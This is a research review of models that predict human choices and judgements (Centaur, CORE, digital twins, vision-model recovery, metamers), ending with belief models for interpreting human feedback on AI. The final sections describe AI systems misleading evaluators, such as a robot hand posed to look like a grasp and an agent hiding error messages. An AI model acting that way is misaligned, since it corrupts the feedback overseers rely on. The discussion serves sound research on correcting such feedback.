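Centaur, the language model trained on choices from 160 experiments, is the most prominent attempt to predict choices across many tasks with one model. Its training data, *Psych-101*, came from about 60,000 people. The developers wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, which keys they pressed and any feedback. They froze the parameters of Llama 3.1 70B, a language model made by Meta, and added new parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number. They then adjusted only the new parameters so that the model assigned a higher probability to the recorded key presses. The training took about five days on a single processor.

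*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* reports training Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and testing it on the rest. Its average penalty was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for cognitive models built for the individual tasks. Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

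Centaur had an advantage in this comparison because it could adapt to a new person using their earlier choices in the session, while each specialised model had a single set of parameters for everyone. Researchers more often fit specialised models to each participant and test them on that participant's remaining trials.

The developers also tested Centaur on three tasks that weren't in its training data. One changed the story of a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, another added a third option to a task that had two, and the last tested logical reasoning.

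| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

The first two results are strong, although the specialised models had to use parameters fitted to the most similar older task. The third is harder to interpret. The questions came from the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers per question. If the experiment did too, assigning equal probability to each answer would have given a loss of 1.61, slightly lower than Centaur's. So Centaur improved on Llama, but may not have predicted people's answers usefully.

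Later work also found that Centaur transfers to new tasks to some extent. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a larger collection with data from 208,021 people. On tasks that Centaur had not trained on, its predictions improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect.

How well a model predicts new people is a poor guide to how well it predicts behaviour in new tasks. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) reproduced Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters, and trained 14 smaller models on the same data. With suitable settings, a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted new participants as well as the reproduction did. All 14 predicted new participants better than the best language model not trained on this data, but only three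 did better on 18 new experiments. The larger models did better on the new experiments, though they had hardly any advantage on the familiar ones.

### Removing the instructions

A model could predict choices well without using the information that people used. For instance, if people tend to repeat their last key press, a model could often predict the next one without using what was on the screen. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* argues that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns in people's past choices.

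*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested this on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. The researchers removed the instructions, replaced them with an order to always output the letter J, or removed everything except the keys people had pressed. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it had only the key presses. They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't really understand instructions. However, it did best when the text was intact.

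The test with misleading instructions is weak evidence for this conclusion. Centaur is meant to predict what a person did, and the people in the transcripts never received the instruction to press J. Once a transcript shows someone pressing other keys, a good model should predict that they will continue. The test with only key presses is a more serious problem for Centaur, because it beat specialised models that had access to what people saw.

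Live Science asked Centaur's developers about these findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no response by publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that four tasks were too few to refute the approach but enough "to shift the burden of proof".

Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on eight of their own models, using 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived each change to the text:

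R = (ln k − penalty after the change) / (ln k − original penalty)

Here k is the number of options, so ln k is the penalty for giving every option the same probability. If there are two options and the penalty rises from 0.50 to 0.53, R is 0.163/0.193, or 0.84. R also averaged 0.84 when the researchers removed the instructions. When they also replaced the details of stimuli and feedback with vague phrases such as "some points", R fell to −0.12. When little but the choices remained, R was −0.26.

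These results support the critics' claim that such models need the instructions very little, but not the claim that past choices are usually enough. The negative values complicate the second point, because a model that merely lacked information could guess evenly and get an R of zero. These models did worse, so they must have made overconfident predictions, perhaps because the altered text was unlike their training data. Training new models on the altered text would show more clearly how much can be predicted without the missing details.

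Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials in two experiments. This barely changed their models' predictions in the experiment with independent trials, but did change them in the one where each question depended on the previous answer. They conclude that such models are useful for estimating noise ceilings in familiar kinds of experiment but don't explain how people choose. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur does the same thing in every experiment, continuing a story about someone taking part in it.

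### Predicting the next choice and simulating a person

Suppose a person can choose between two buttons, one of which pays 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 trials, the rates swap without warning. The person picks the first button through trial 55, notices the change, and picks the second through trial 100. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first. But if we run the model on its own choices instead of the person's, it will choose the same button forever.

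*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur on a task like this. Centaur predicted individual choices better than Llama, but when it played by itself it adapted less well to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. The choices it predicted came from a simulated learner, so this part of the study didn't compare Centaur with people directly.

Another task, which did use human data, has people choose between two options either once or six times. They explore more when they have six choices, since they can use what they learn. Centaur's developers had reported that in simulations of this task it scored about as many points as people did (54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't reproduce the effect of having more choices, or people's growing tendency to pick the better option. The two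 teams measured different things, and a model can match people's total score without making its choices in a realistic order. On a card-sorting task outside its training data, Centaur did worse than a specialised model at both prediction and simulation.

Jeffery Bowers of the University of Bristol and his colleagues ran their own tests of Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the university's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

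Two of Centaur's developers have since built a very different model, CORE, and tested it in both ways. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) say that a good fit to choices is necessary but not sufficient for a model of cognition, which is close to what the critics had argued. CORE has about 450,000 parameters and consists of layers of memory that store the difference between what the model predicted and what it received. Binz and Schulz fitted it to seven million choices from 137 experiments.

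CORE's average penalty on choices from new sessions was 0.44, and Centaur's was 0.65. CORE did better in 47 of 62 studies. But the comparison was uneven, because CORE had trained on other sessions of all these experiments, while Centaur had trained on an earlier, smaller collection that probably lacked some of the tasks. The researchers had also rewritten the transcripts since Centaur's training.

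Binz and Schulz then had CORE play the experiments on its own and checked for 67 effects that the original studies had reported. It reproduced 50 of them, including all 11 about exploration but only 7 of 12 about language and social judgement. Reproducing effects is better evidence than prediction alone, since the rule of repeating the last choice would fail most such tests. Still, CORE had trained on human data from these same experiments, so the simulations don't show whether it could predict an effect in a new experiment. Researchers can test such models further with model recovery and with stimuli chosen so that rival models predict different choices.

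### Predicting a group and predicting one person

Suppose 60% of a group would answer "yes" to a question. A model that gives every member a 60% chance of saying "yes" predicts the group's average perfectly. But if we use it to simulate each member's answer, it will match the real answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Always predicting "yes" would be right for 60% of the members, but would put the group's average at 100% instead of 60%.

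Models can predict how groups answer surveys quite accurately. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error as the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the predicted distribution to match the real one. The error was about 4.5% for questions held out of training but drawn from familiar families of surveys. Using the national figure for every group gave an error of 5.6%. Much of the accuracy therefore came from predicting how the country as a whole answers, which reveals little about any particular person.

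A model of one particular person is often called a digital twin. The best-known digital twin project is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the researchers interviewed 1,052 people in the United States for two hours each, then gave the interviews to language models, which answered questions as those people. The participants took the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, and repeated it two weeks later. The simulations predicted participants' answers about 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own, compared with about 70% for simulations given only demographic facts. The interview-based simulations predicted personality traits and behaviour in economic games about equally well.

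The 15-point gain suggests that the interviews contained useful information about individuals. The 85% is harder to interpret because it isn't corrected for guessing. The study's results for individual questions show why this matters. Three of the questions ask whether the government spends too little, too much or about the right amount on something.

| Spending on | Accuracy | Retest-normalised accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
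|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Helping Black Americans | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Space exploration | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

The accuracy of 0.33 on space exploration is no better than random guessing among three answers, although the normalised score is 0.45. The simulations were most accurate about health, but they were much better at telling people apart on the question about helping Black Americans. This can happen if most people give the same answer about health, because a model that predicts that answer for everyone will usually be right even though it doesn't identify who disagrees.

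Binz and colleagues tested whether personal details help to predict individual choices in experiments. Before each transcript, they inserted a short interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores, when available. The effect on predictions was negligible, ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. It was no larger in developmental studies, where age is known to affect behaviour.

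This is consistent with the results from the long interviews. Two hours of conversation contain far more than a few personal details, and people may have discussed topics that the survey also covers. The models in the second study also had each participant's earlier choices as input, which may have revealed most of what the personal details would have added. But the result counts against the common practice of giving a language model someone's age and nationality and treating its answers as that person's.

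### Why seeming human is weak evidence

People often judge how realistic a simulation is by whether it behaves as they expect a person to. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, found a reason to distrust this test. They asked several language models to predict people's choices between gambles in 9,831 problems, each of which at least 15 people had answered. By the study's standard, the rational choice was the gamble with the higher expected value. For example, a 50% chance of $12 is worth $6 on average, so it beats a certain $5, although many people would take the $5.

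People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this standard. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting those choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the standard but only 0.61 with people's choices. In its predictions, people picked the better gamble far more consistently than they actually do. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what humans had chosen.

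Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. Reasoning raised the correlation between its predictions and people's choices from 0.60 to 0.64, but also raised the average squared error from 0.14 to 0.16. This can happen because a model that reasons tends to predict that everyone will choose the same gamble. If 60% of people choose it, predicting 100% gives a squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.01 for predicting 50%.

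Liu and colleagues also studied the reverse problem of inferring what someone likes from their choice. Earlier psychological research had found that people make these inferences as if others chose rationally, even though they often choose irrationally themselves. Liu and colleagues gave language models 47 such problems that people had already answered. Although GPT-4o was wrong about how people choose, its inferences from their choices had a correlation of 0.97 with people's inferences and 0.95 with those of a rational model.

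A human judge may therefore prefer an inaccurate simulation. Suppose people take the better gamble 65% of the time, a judge expects them to take it 90% of the time, and a simulated person takes it 92% of the time. The judge will find the simulation more humanlike than real choices. Comparing the simulation with recorded choices avoids this problem.

The models in this study date from 2024, but newer ones may not be better in this respect. Binz and colleagues compared language models before and after the training that turns them into useful assistants. This training made them worse at predicting people's choices, and in the Qwen family the gap grew with each generation, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The largest gaps were in reasoning and language tasks. The researchers suggest that models trained to reason correctly may lose what they had learned about human biases.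 Their study measured the overall fit to choices and didn't test whether the models predict more rational choices than people make.

### Predicting judgements of image quality

Most of these experiments concern learning and decisions, but the same questions arise in perception. *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (Zhao, Lin and Zhu, 2026) models how people decide which of two images is closer to a reference image. The model represents each image as a cloud of possible internal responses, as Greengard and colleagues' model does for colours. It draws one response from each of the three clouds and chooses the image whose response is closer to the reference's. The positions of the clouds come from a neural network whose layers resemble stages of visual processing in primates. Zhao, Lin and Zhu fitted the rest of the model to people's choices.

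Different people answered each question, so the noise ceiling depends on how much they disagree. If 80% prefer image A, a model that always predicts A will be right 80% of the time, and no model can do better. Two people chosen at random will agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other. This happened in one collection of distorted images, PieAPP, but not in the other, BAPPS.

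| | BAPPS | PieAPP |
|---|---|---|
| Noise ceiling | 79.7% | 76.6% |
| Agreement between two people | 73.1% | 68.7% |
| Agreement between model and people | 68.8% | 71.0% |
| Model's share of the ceiling, corrected for guessing | 63% | 79% |

The difference between the collections may be partly due to sample size. BAPPS has only five answers per question, and five answers can't split evenly. Even if everyone chose at random, the formula would give an average ceiling of about 69%, when the true ceiling is 50%. PieAPP has up to 40 answers per question, so its ceiling is more reliable. The true ceiling for BAPPS is probably lower than 79.7%, which would put the model closer to it.

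A model trained on BAPPS predicted judgements in PieAPP almost as well as one trained on PieAPP itself. The BAPPS-trained model did much worse on NIGHTS, where the images differ in content and not just in blur or compression. The judgements also seem to rely on different amounts of information. The model needed 3 dimensions for BAPPS, 9 for PieAPP and 96 for NIGHTS to reach 95% of its best improvement over guessing. So a model that is good at predicting whether evaluators will notice blur may still be bad at predicting whether they will notice that an image shows the wrong thing.

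The model also estimates how noisy the internal response to each image is, but Zhao and colleagues warn against reading this noise as people's uncertainty about the image. Doubling both every distance in the model's internal space and the spread of every cloud would leave all its predictions unchanged, so the choices can't determine the size of the noise separately from the distances. The researchers suggest recording neural activity while people judge the images, or asking people to compare images with different content.

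## Why the best-predicting model may misrepresent the person

The learned human model that best predicts an evaluator's choices may still differ from the evaluator internally. For example, two clips that the model represents as similar may not seem similar to the evaluator. To infer that the quantities inside the model resemble the evaluator's own, we would have to assume that models that make the same choices work in similar ways inside. We would also have to assume that the candidates include a model that matches the evaluator, and that the comparison would pick it out.

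### The same choices from different networks

Two small networks can make the same choice every time and still differ internally. Suppose each network scores clips of the robot hand by how close the hand is to the ball (c) and how well the ball's movement matches the hand's (m).

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First internal value | c | c + m |
| Second internal value | m | m |
| Score | 2 × first + 3 × second | 2 × first + 1 × second |

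Both scores equal 2c + 3m, so the networks approve the same clips. Network A represents a clip with closeness only (c = 1, m = 0) as (1, 0) and a clip with matching movement only (c = 0, m = 1) as (0, 1), which differ in both values. Network B represents the same two clips as (1, 0) and (1, 1), which share their first value. Researchers who used these networks to find out whether the evaluator sees the clips as alike would get a different answer from each.

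*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies networks of this kind, whose two layers only multiply and add, and proves that the same outputs can come from almost any internal representation. In one demonstration, a network correctly places items in a hierarchy while its internal values for those items, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. Neither accurate predictions for new inputs nor resistance to noise in the inputs rules out such solutions. But if a network has to resist noise in its own weights, its representations must reflect the task. Simulations of more realistic, nonlinear networks showed the same pattern. Similar internals are therefore more plausible if both the person and the model have to tolerate such noise, but testing predictions on held-back choices doesn't check whether they do.

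### Twenty vision models in one task

Researchers may pick the wrong model even if different internals lead to different choices. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, used model recovery to measure how often this happens. They simulated choices from a known model, fitted all the candidate models to those choices, and checked whether the original model predicted them best.

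In their task, people see three photographs, such as a dog, a cat and a car, and pick the odd one out. The data contain about 4.5 million judgements of 1,854 photographs. Avitan and Golan took 20 neural networks trained on images in various ways and represented each photograph by the features in a network's final layer. They used these features to calculate the similarity S of each pair, then predicted choices by extending the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for pairs of clips:

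P(car) = exp(S(dog, cat)/T) / [exp(S(dog, cat)/T) + exp(S(dog, car)/T) + exp(S(cat, car)/T)]

The car is the likely choice if the dog and cat are the most similar pair. A higher T makes choices more random.

Without any fitting, the networks predicted 37–54% of people's choices, where guessing would give 33%. The researchers then mixed each network's features in whatever proportions best predicted the human data, which raised accuracy to 51–60%. For a network with 1,024 features, this meant fitting a table of more than a million numbers.

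They estimated the noise ceiling from 1,000 sets of photographs, each judged by about 30 people. They predicted each person's answer from the most common answer among the others, and were right 67.8% of the time. They then adjusted T so that each fitted network's simulated choices were as inconsistent as people's, because more consistent choices would have made recovery look easier than it is.

The researchers then treated each fitted network in turn as the person. They simulated its choices, refitted all 20 networks from scratch, and tested the refitted networks on photographs not used for fitting. With a few thousand choices to fit, the network that had generated the choices predicted best less than 20% of the time. This happened less than half the time with 100,000 choices, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million.

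The comparison is much better than guessing, which would pick the right network 5% of the time. But the conditions were favourable, because the correct network was always among the candidates and the fitting method matched the way the data arose. With ten more networks in the comparison, recovery levelled off at around 70%. In that larger set, the winner was of the right architectural type (convolutional network or vision transformer) only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between two equally common types.

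The mistakes were also systematic. Four of the 20 networks ranked worse than second, on average, at predicting their own simulated choices. Another network, OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, often made the best predictions when a different network had produced the data. It also had the highest accuracy on the real human data, though not by a significant margin. A win for this network is therefore weaker evidence than the overall recovery rate suggests. For example, if a network won all 30 simulations based on its own choices and another 30 based on other networks' choices, half of its wins would be wrong.

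### Flexible fitting

One cause of the mistakes is that fitting makes the networks more alike. Before fitting, they differed widely in which photographs they represented as similar, but afterwards the similarities they represented all resembled those in the human data. When fitting had changed a network a lot, the other networks tended to predict its simulated choices relatively well. The networks that often went unrecognised had started far from the human pattern and needed large changes.

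Another factor is how many independent directions a network's features vary in after fitting. Avitan and Golan measured this by effective dimensionality, which would be 10 if the variation were spread equally over ten directions. It was 16 for CLIP ResNet-50 and 218 for EfficientNet B7, one of the networks that often went unrecognised. Perhaps a network with many dimensions is harder to refit to the noisy choices it generated, so a simpler network predicts them better. These correlations come from only 20 networks, so they don't establish what causes the errors. But the size of the fitted table doesn't seem to explain them, because recovery didn't improve when the researchers reduced every network to 500 features.

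Researchers could fit the networks less, but the networks then predict people less well. The table gives average accuracies on the human data across the 20 networks.

| What researchers can adjust | Numbers fitted for 1,024 features | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 43% | 17 points |
| The weight of each feature | 1,024 | 49% | 16 points |
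| Any mixture of features | 1,048,576 | 55% | 9 points |

As accuracy rose, model recovery got worse. The amount of fitting also affects which networks look most human. ConvNeXt Large ranked sixth without fitting and sixteenth with full fitting. Neither ranking is clearly the right one. A network that has the same features as people but gives colour too much weight might fail a test without fitting, even though this fault is easy to correct.

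Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, found a similar drawback to flexibility when they compared 35 vision models with each other. A method that allowed any linear mixture of features separated families of models with a d′ of 2.02, while one that compared similarities without fitting reached 3.95. However, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, argue that accuracy and identification need not conflict. They propose allowing only the adjustments needed to turn one real subject's brain responses into another's. In simulations with networks that differed only in their random starting points and order of training data, the best adjustment accounted for how each unit converts its input into output. It predicted responses and distinguished layers better than a linear mixture did. Both a very strict method,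 which matched individual units, and a very flexible one were worse at telling layers apart.

Thobani and colleagues studied neural responses, which provide many measurements per stimulus. Each odd-one-out judgement provides only one choice among three, so their results don't show that the same solution would work for choices. But we could apply the principle to evaluators. If two evaluators differ only in their criterion and their sensory noise, researchers could let a model adjust only those two quantities for each person.

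### Ten trials from one person

One person can't supply millions of judgements, because at five seconds each, 4.2 million would take about 5,800 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Researchers therefore pool many people's answers, and the resulting model may not describe any of them. More data from one person also brings diminishing returns. In Helzner's simulations, doubling the number of choices cut only 27% from the error in estimates of how closely an agent followed expected utility.

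Flexible models of individuals need even more data. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which models how people learn what others value, tested parameter recovery for models of increasing size. The correlation between true and recovered values fell from 0.97 with one parameter to 0.44 with nine.

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tried to classify how individuals change their beliefs about an AI system. 240 people did ten trials in each of three tasks: grammar, travel planning and answering questions about images. On each trial they saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was correct, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be correct in future.

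The researchers compared 18 models of these reports. One assumes that people never update. Others assume that people update by a modified Bayes' rule, react differently to successes and failures, or change their report only after strong enough evidence. The model with no updating best described 233 of the 656 sequences of reports they classified, more than any other model. They then simulated 25 sequences from each of several models, using the same ten-trial design, and checked how often the model that generated a sequence was also the one that best described it.

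| Model that produced the reports | Correct recoveries |
|---|---|
| No updating | 60% |
| Updates only after strong enough evidence | 48% |
| Reacts differently to successes and failures | 40% |
| Four other models | 4–16% |

Random guessing among 18 models would be right about 6% of the time, so some of these models were hardly recoverable. The percentages are also rough, because with 25 simulations the 95% confidence interval for the highest one runs from about 41% to 77%.

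Rounding is one reason the models are hard to tell apart. Suppose someone starts 70% confident in the AI and gives this belief as much weight as ten observations. After a success, a failure and another success, Bayes' rule moves the belief to 73%, then 67%, then 69%. A person who rounds to the nearest ten will report 70% every time, just like someone who ignores the evidence. The researchers' selection rule also penalises extra parameters, which favours the simpler account when both fit the data. Similarly, in simulations by Ostwald and colleagues, model comparisons tended to miss learning when the learning rate was low.

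Biswas and colleagues therefore call the winning models "descriptive motifs" rather than diagnoses of individuals. Their data also show how an average can mislead. Across all trials, reports moved about half as far as their Bayesian benchmark. But 67% of reports didn't move, and the rest followed the benchmark closely, with a slope of 0.95. A model in which everyone moves about half as far as the benchmark might predict the average well but describe few individual responses. The 0.95 slope doesn't prove that people update correctly when they update, though, because it excludes every trial on which they should have moved and didn't.

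### Choosing stimuli on which models disagree

Researchers can learn more from a limited number of trials by choosing stimuli for which the models make different predictions. Suppose one model predicts that an evaluator will approve a clip if the hand is touching the ball, and another predicts approval if the hand overlaps the ball in the picture. Their predictions match on 95% of ordinary clips, because a hand that overlaps the ball is usually touching it. In 200 random clips, they will differ on about 10, and only those can show which model is better. If researchers instead choose 200 clips on which the predictions differ, such as ones where the hand stops in front of the ball without touching it, all 200 can help distinguish the models.

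If the evaluator sides with the overlap model on 70% of the disputed clips, that model is expected to lead by only four correct answers in a random sample of 200 clips, of which about 10 are disputed. With exactly 10 disputed clips, it has an 85% chance of finishing ahead, a 10% chance of a tie and a 5% chance of finishing behind. If all 200 clips are disputed, it is expected to win by 140 to 60 and is extremely unlikely to tie or finish behind.

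In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) explain why ordinary test images often fail to reveal differences between models. A network might distinguish pets from wild animals by the type of camera used, because owners use phones and wildlife photographers use professional equipment. It would agree with people on most photographs from the same source as its training images, while using a cue that people ignore.

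The researchers created images that networks classified differently. To make an image that network A reads as a 7 and network B as a 3, they started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the score

min{A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3), 1 − B(7)}

Here A(7) is the probability that A assigns to a 7 being present, and so on. If A assigns 90% to a 7 and 5% to a 3, while B assigns 10% and 85%, the score is 0.85. The score is high only if both networks are confident and disagree. A person's answer can't agree with both, so it is evidence against at least one of them.

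They compared nine models of digit recognition with the judgements of 30 people on 720 such images and 100 ordinary ones. The best model learned what images of each digit look like, but it still fell short of the noise ceiling. On the ordinary digits, it predicted people less well than the models that learned only to tell digits apart. In a second experiment, with small photographs of objects, the best model also differed between ordinary and controversial images. The true model should have predicted people best on both kinds, so none of the candidates was equivalent to human recognition. Researchers who want to forecast judgements of ordinary images should also keep some random ones in the test.

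Later work applied the method to language. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, asked 100 people which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter. The study tested how well nine language models, all much older than today's, predicted these choices. The models did not differ significantly on random pairs of sentences. They differed significantly in many comparisons when the pairs were chosen because two models disagreed, and GPT-2 and RoBERTa did best. The researchers also altered natural sentences so that a given model rated the new versions as no less probable. People generally chose the originals, and every model scored below chance on these pairs. These scores are good evidence of specific faults, but they underestimate everyday accuracy because the researchers designed the sentences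 to expose errors.

### Stimuli that a model treats as identical

Researchers can also test a model without comparing it to a rival. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) created metamers, which are physically different stimuli that a system processes as equivalent, for networks that recognise images or speech. They recorded a network's activity at one stage for a natural image, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. Later stages receive only this activity, so the network classifies the adjusted noise as it does the original image. If people's recognition discarded the same information, they should recognise the adjusted noise too.

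When people chose among 16 categories, they recognised metamers from the early stages of the networks, but for ten standard vision networks their accuracy fell to near chance at the latest stages. Many of these images looked like noise, although the networks classified them confidently enough to pass any test of matching. Two speech networks gave similar results. These failures were not obvious from how well the networks predicted brain activity. Four of the first five vision networks ranked among the top 11 on a standard benchmark of such predictions, and across 26 networks, benchmark scores had no significant correlation with how recognisable the metamers were.

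Other networks usually couldn't recognise these metamers either, which suggests that each network ignores differences that other networks detect. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that people recognised metamers more easily when they were made for several networks at once. Feather and colleagues also improved recognition by training networks on images altered to mislead them, but metamers from the late stages of these networks remained harder to recognise than natural images.

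If a network fails this test, its representation is not enough to explain human recognition, though the brain might still contain that representation alongside others. Passing shows much less, because a model that merely copied its input would pass without explaining how people recognise anything. Its only metamer for an image would be the image itself.

### Models that nobody proposed

Tests on disputed clips could reject the model based on touching and leave the one based on overlap. But the evaluator might be judging by the hand's shadow, which usually falls on the ball when the two overlap. Unless someone proposes the shadow model, researchers have no reason to look for clips that separate shadow from overlap. Researchers can use selected stimuli to reject candidate models, but not to show that the remaining one is better than models nobody has thought of. Avitan and Golan make the same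 point about model recovery, which is necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy comparison because the true model is never among the candidates in a real experiment.

Automated searches can widen the set of candidate models. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes AUTO-PSYCH, a system of AI agents that proposes cognitive models and runs experiments to compare them. When a known model generated the data, the best model AUTO-PSYCH discovered consistently matched the known model better than any of the starting models did. But the researchers measured the match by comparing predictions, so the discovered model could still have reached its predictions in a different way. Finding a model that researchers built also doesn't guarantee that the system can find whatever produces a person's choices.

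### When prediction is enough

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a model's internals are right. Avitan and Golan give the example of brain–computer interfaces, where accurate predictions are useful whatever the mechanism. A company choosing how much to compress its images needs to know only whether viewers will notice the difference. A developer could also use a learned human model to forecast how many clips evaluators will approve next week, or to pick out clips that evaluators are likely to disagree about and send them for a second opinion. In each case, the new stimuli should resemble those in the tests, and the developer can keep checking the forecasts against real answers.

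Accurately predicting evaluators' approval is not enough to correct their mistakes. The predictions may also stop being accurate if developers train an AI system to maximise predicted approval, because training would favour whatever scores highest. That could include clips that the model rates as successful grasps but the evaluator would reject.

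## Using a model of an evaluator's beliefs to interpret feedback on AI

Evaluators judge the behaviour they think they saw, so their approval of the misplaced robot hand may be evidence that they value grasping. Lang and Forré propose interpreting such feedback with a belief model, a model of what an evaluator believes about the behaviour being judged.

### Features and believed features

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) represented an evaluator's belief as a set of probabilities, one for each sequence of events that could have produced what the evaluator saw. In one example, an agent can hide error messages while installing software, so an evaluator who sees an empty log has to judge the probability that the agent hid an error. Lang and Forré doubt that people form probabilities over entire sequences of events, and assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as "the hand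 grasped the ball", each of which can be present to some degree.

Their theory uses three lists of numbers. For a behaviour ξ, the list λ(ξ) gives the degree to which each feature was really present. For an observation o, such as a video of the behaviour, the list ε(o) gives the degree to which the evaluator believes each feature was present. The list R gives the value of each feature to the evaluator. Then

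true value of the behaviour = Σ λ(ξ) × R

feedback = Σ ε(o) × R

where each sum runs over the features. Since R appears in both formulas, researchers who know λ and ε can work out R from the feedback and then use it to calculate what the behaviour was really worth.

### The robot hand with two features

Suppose the only features are "grasped" and "in front". In the misleading clip, the hand was only in front of the ball, so the true features are (0, 1). If an evaluator gives the clip a score of 1, the values we can infer from that score depend on what the evaluator believed happened in the clip.

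| Evaluator's belief | ε(o) | What the score implies |
|---|---|---|
| The hand grasped the ball | (1, 0) | Grasping is worth 1, and the value of being in front is unknown |
| The hand was in front of the ball | (0, 1) | Being in front is worth 1, and the value of grasping is unknown |
| The hand probably grasped the ball | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 × value of grasping + 0.2 × value of being in front = 1 |

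Ordinary training credits the feedback to what actually happened, which amounts to assuming that the evaluator saw the hand in front of the ball.

Suppose the evaluator watches another clip from the side, plainly sees the hand stop in front of the ball, and gives a score of 0, so being in front is worth 0. If the evaluator was sure of a grasp in the original clip, grasping is worth 1, and if they were 80% sure, it is worth 1.25. Either way, the original clip deserved a 0. The two scores also count against the possibility that the evaluator believed the hand was in front in the original clip, because being in front would then have to be worth both 1 and 0.

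Feedback doesn't always show that a belief model is wrong, as it does here. If the other clip had shown an obvious grasp and received a 1, all three beliefs would still fit the feedback. For example, the evaluator could have seen the original clip correctly and valued both features equally.

### When feedback leaves values open

Lang and Forré use an example about computer code to show when feedback fails to determine values. Here is a simplified version with invented scores. The table shows what an evaluator believes about each piece of code.

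| Code | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Validity must be worth 3, simplicity 1 and a syntax error −2. But the evaluator missed a security vulnerability in code C and believed that none of the code had one, so the scores fit equally well whether a vulnerability is worth −5 or +5. A system trained on a wrong guess about this value could learn to add vulnerabilities.

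Researchers can use the evaluator's own values to correct C's score, even if the evaluator doesn't notice the flaw in C. Suppose the evaluator notices a vulnerability in another piece of valid code, D, and gives it −2. Validity contributes 3, so the vulnerability must contribute −5, and C should also have received −2 instead of 3.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the feedback leaves no doubt about the value of any possible behaviour. A model is guaranteed to be complete if the true features of every behaviour are a weighted sum of feature lists that the evaluator believed at some point. For instance, the true features of C are the same as the believed features of D.

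Prior knowledge of the evaluator's values can also remove ambiguity. In another example, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and can press a button. The evaluator watches from below and can't tell certain mirror-image positions apart. Adding 1 to the value of pressing in one position and subtracting 1 in its mirror image would leave the feedback unchanged, because the evaluator thinks both equally likely. The ambiguity disappears if researchers can assume that the evaluator values a scene and its mirror image equally.

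The theory mostly assumes that evaluators can give numerical scores. If they only compare clips, researchers can't detect a constant added to every score. Lang and Forré show that this is harmless when the feature strengths always add up to the same total, but it can distort the inferred values when the total varies.

### Models that cover the true one

These results make the strong assumption that the belief model is known. A belief model can also be correct but useless. For example, a model could have a single feature, "goodness", and record how much goodness each behaviour has and how much the evaluator thinks the behaviour has. This model would fit any feedback, but researchers would have to know what the evaluator values before they could write it down. A belief model helps only if it is easier to obtain than the evaluator's values.

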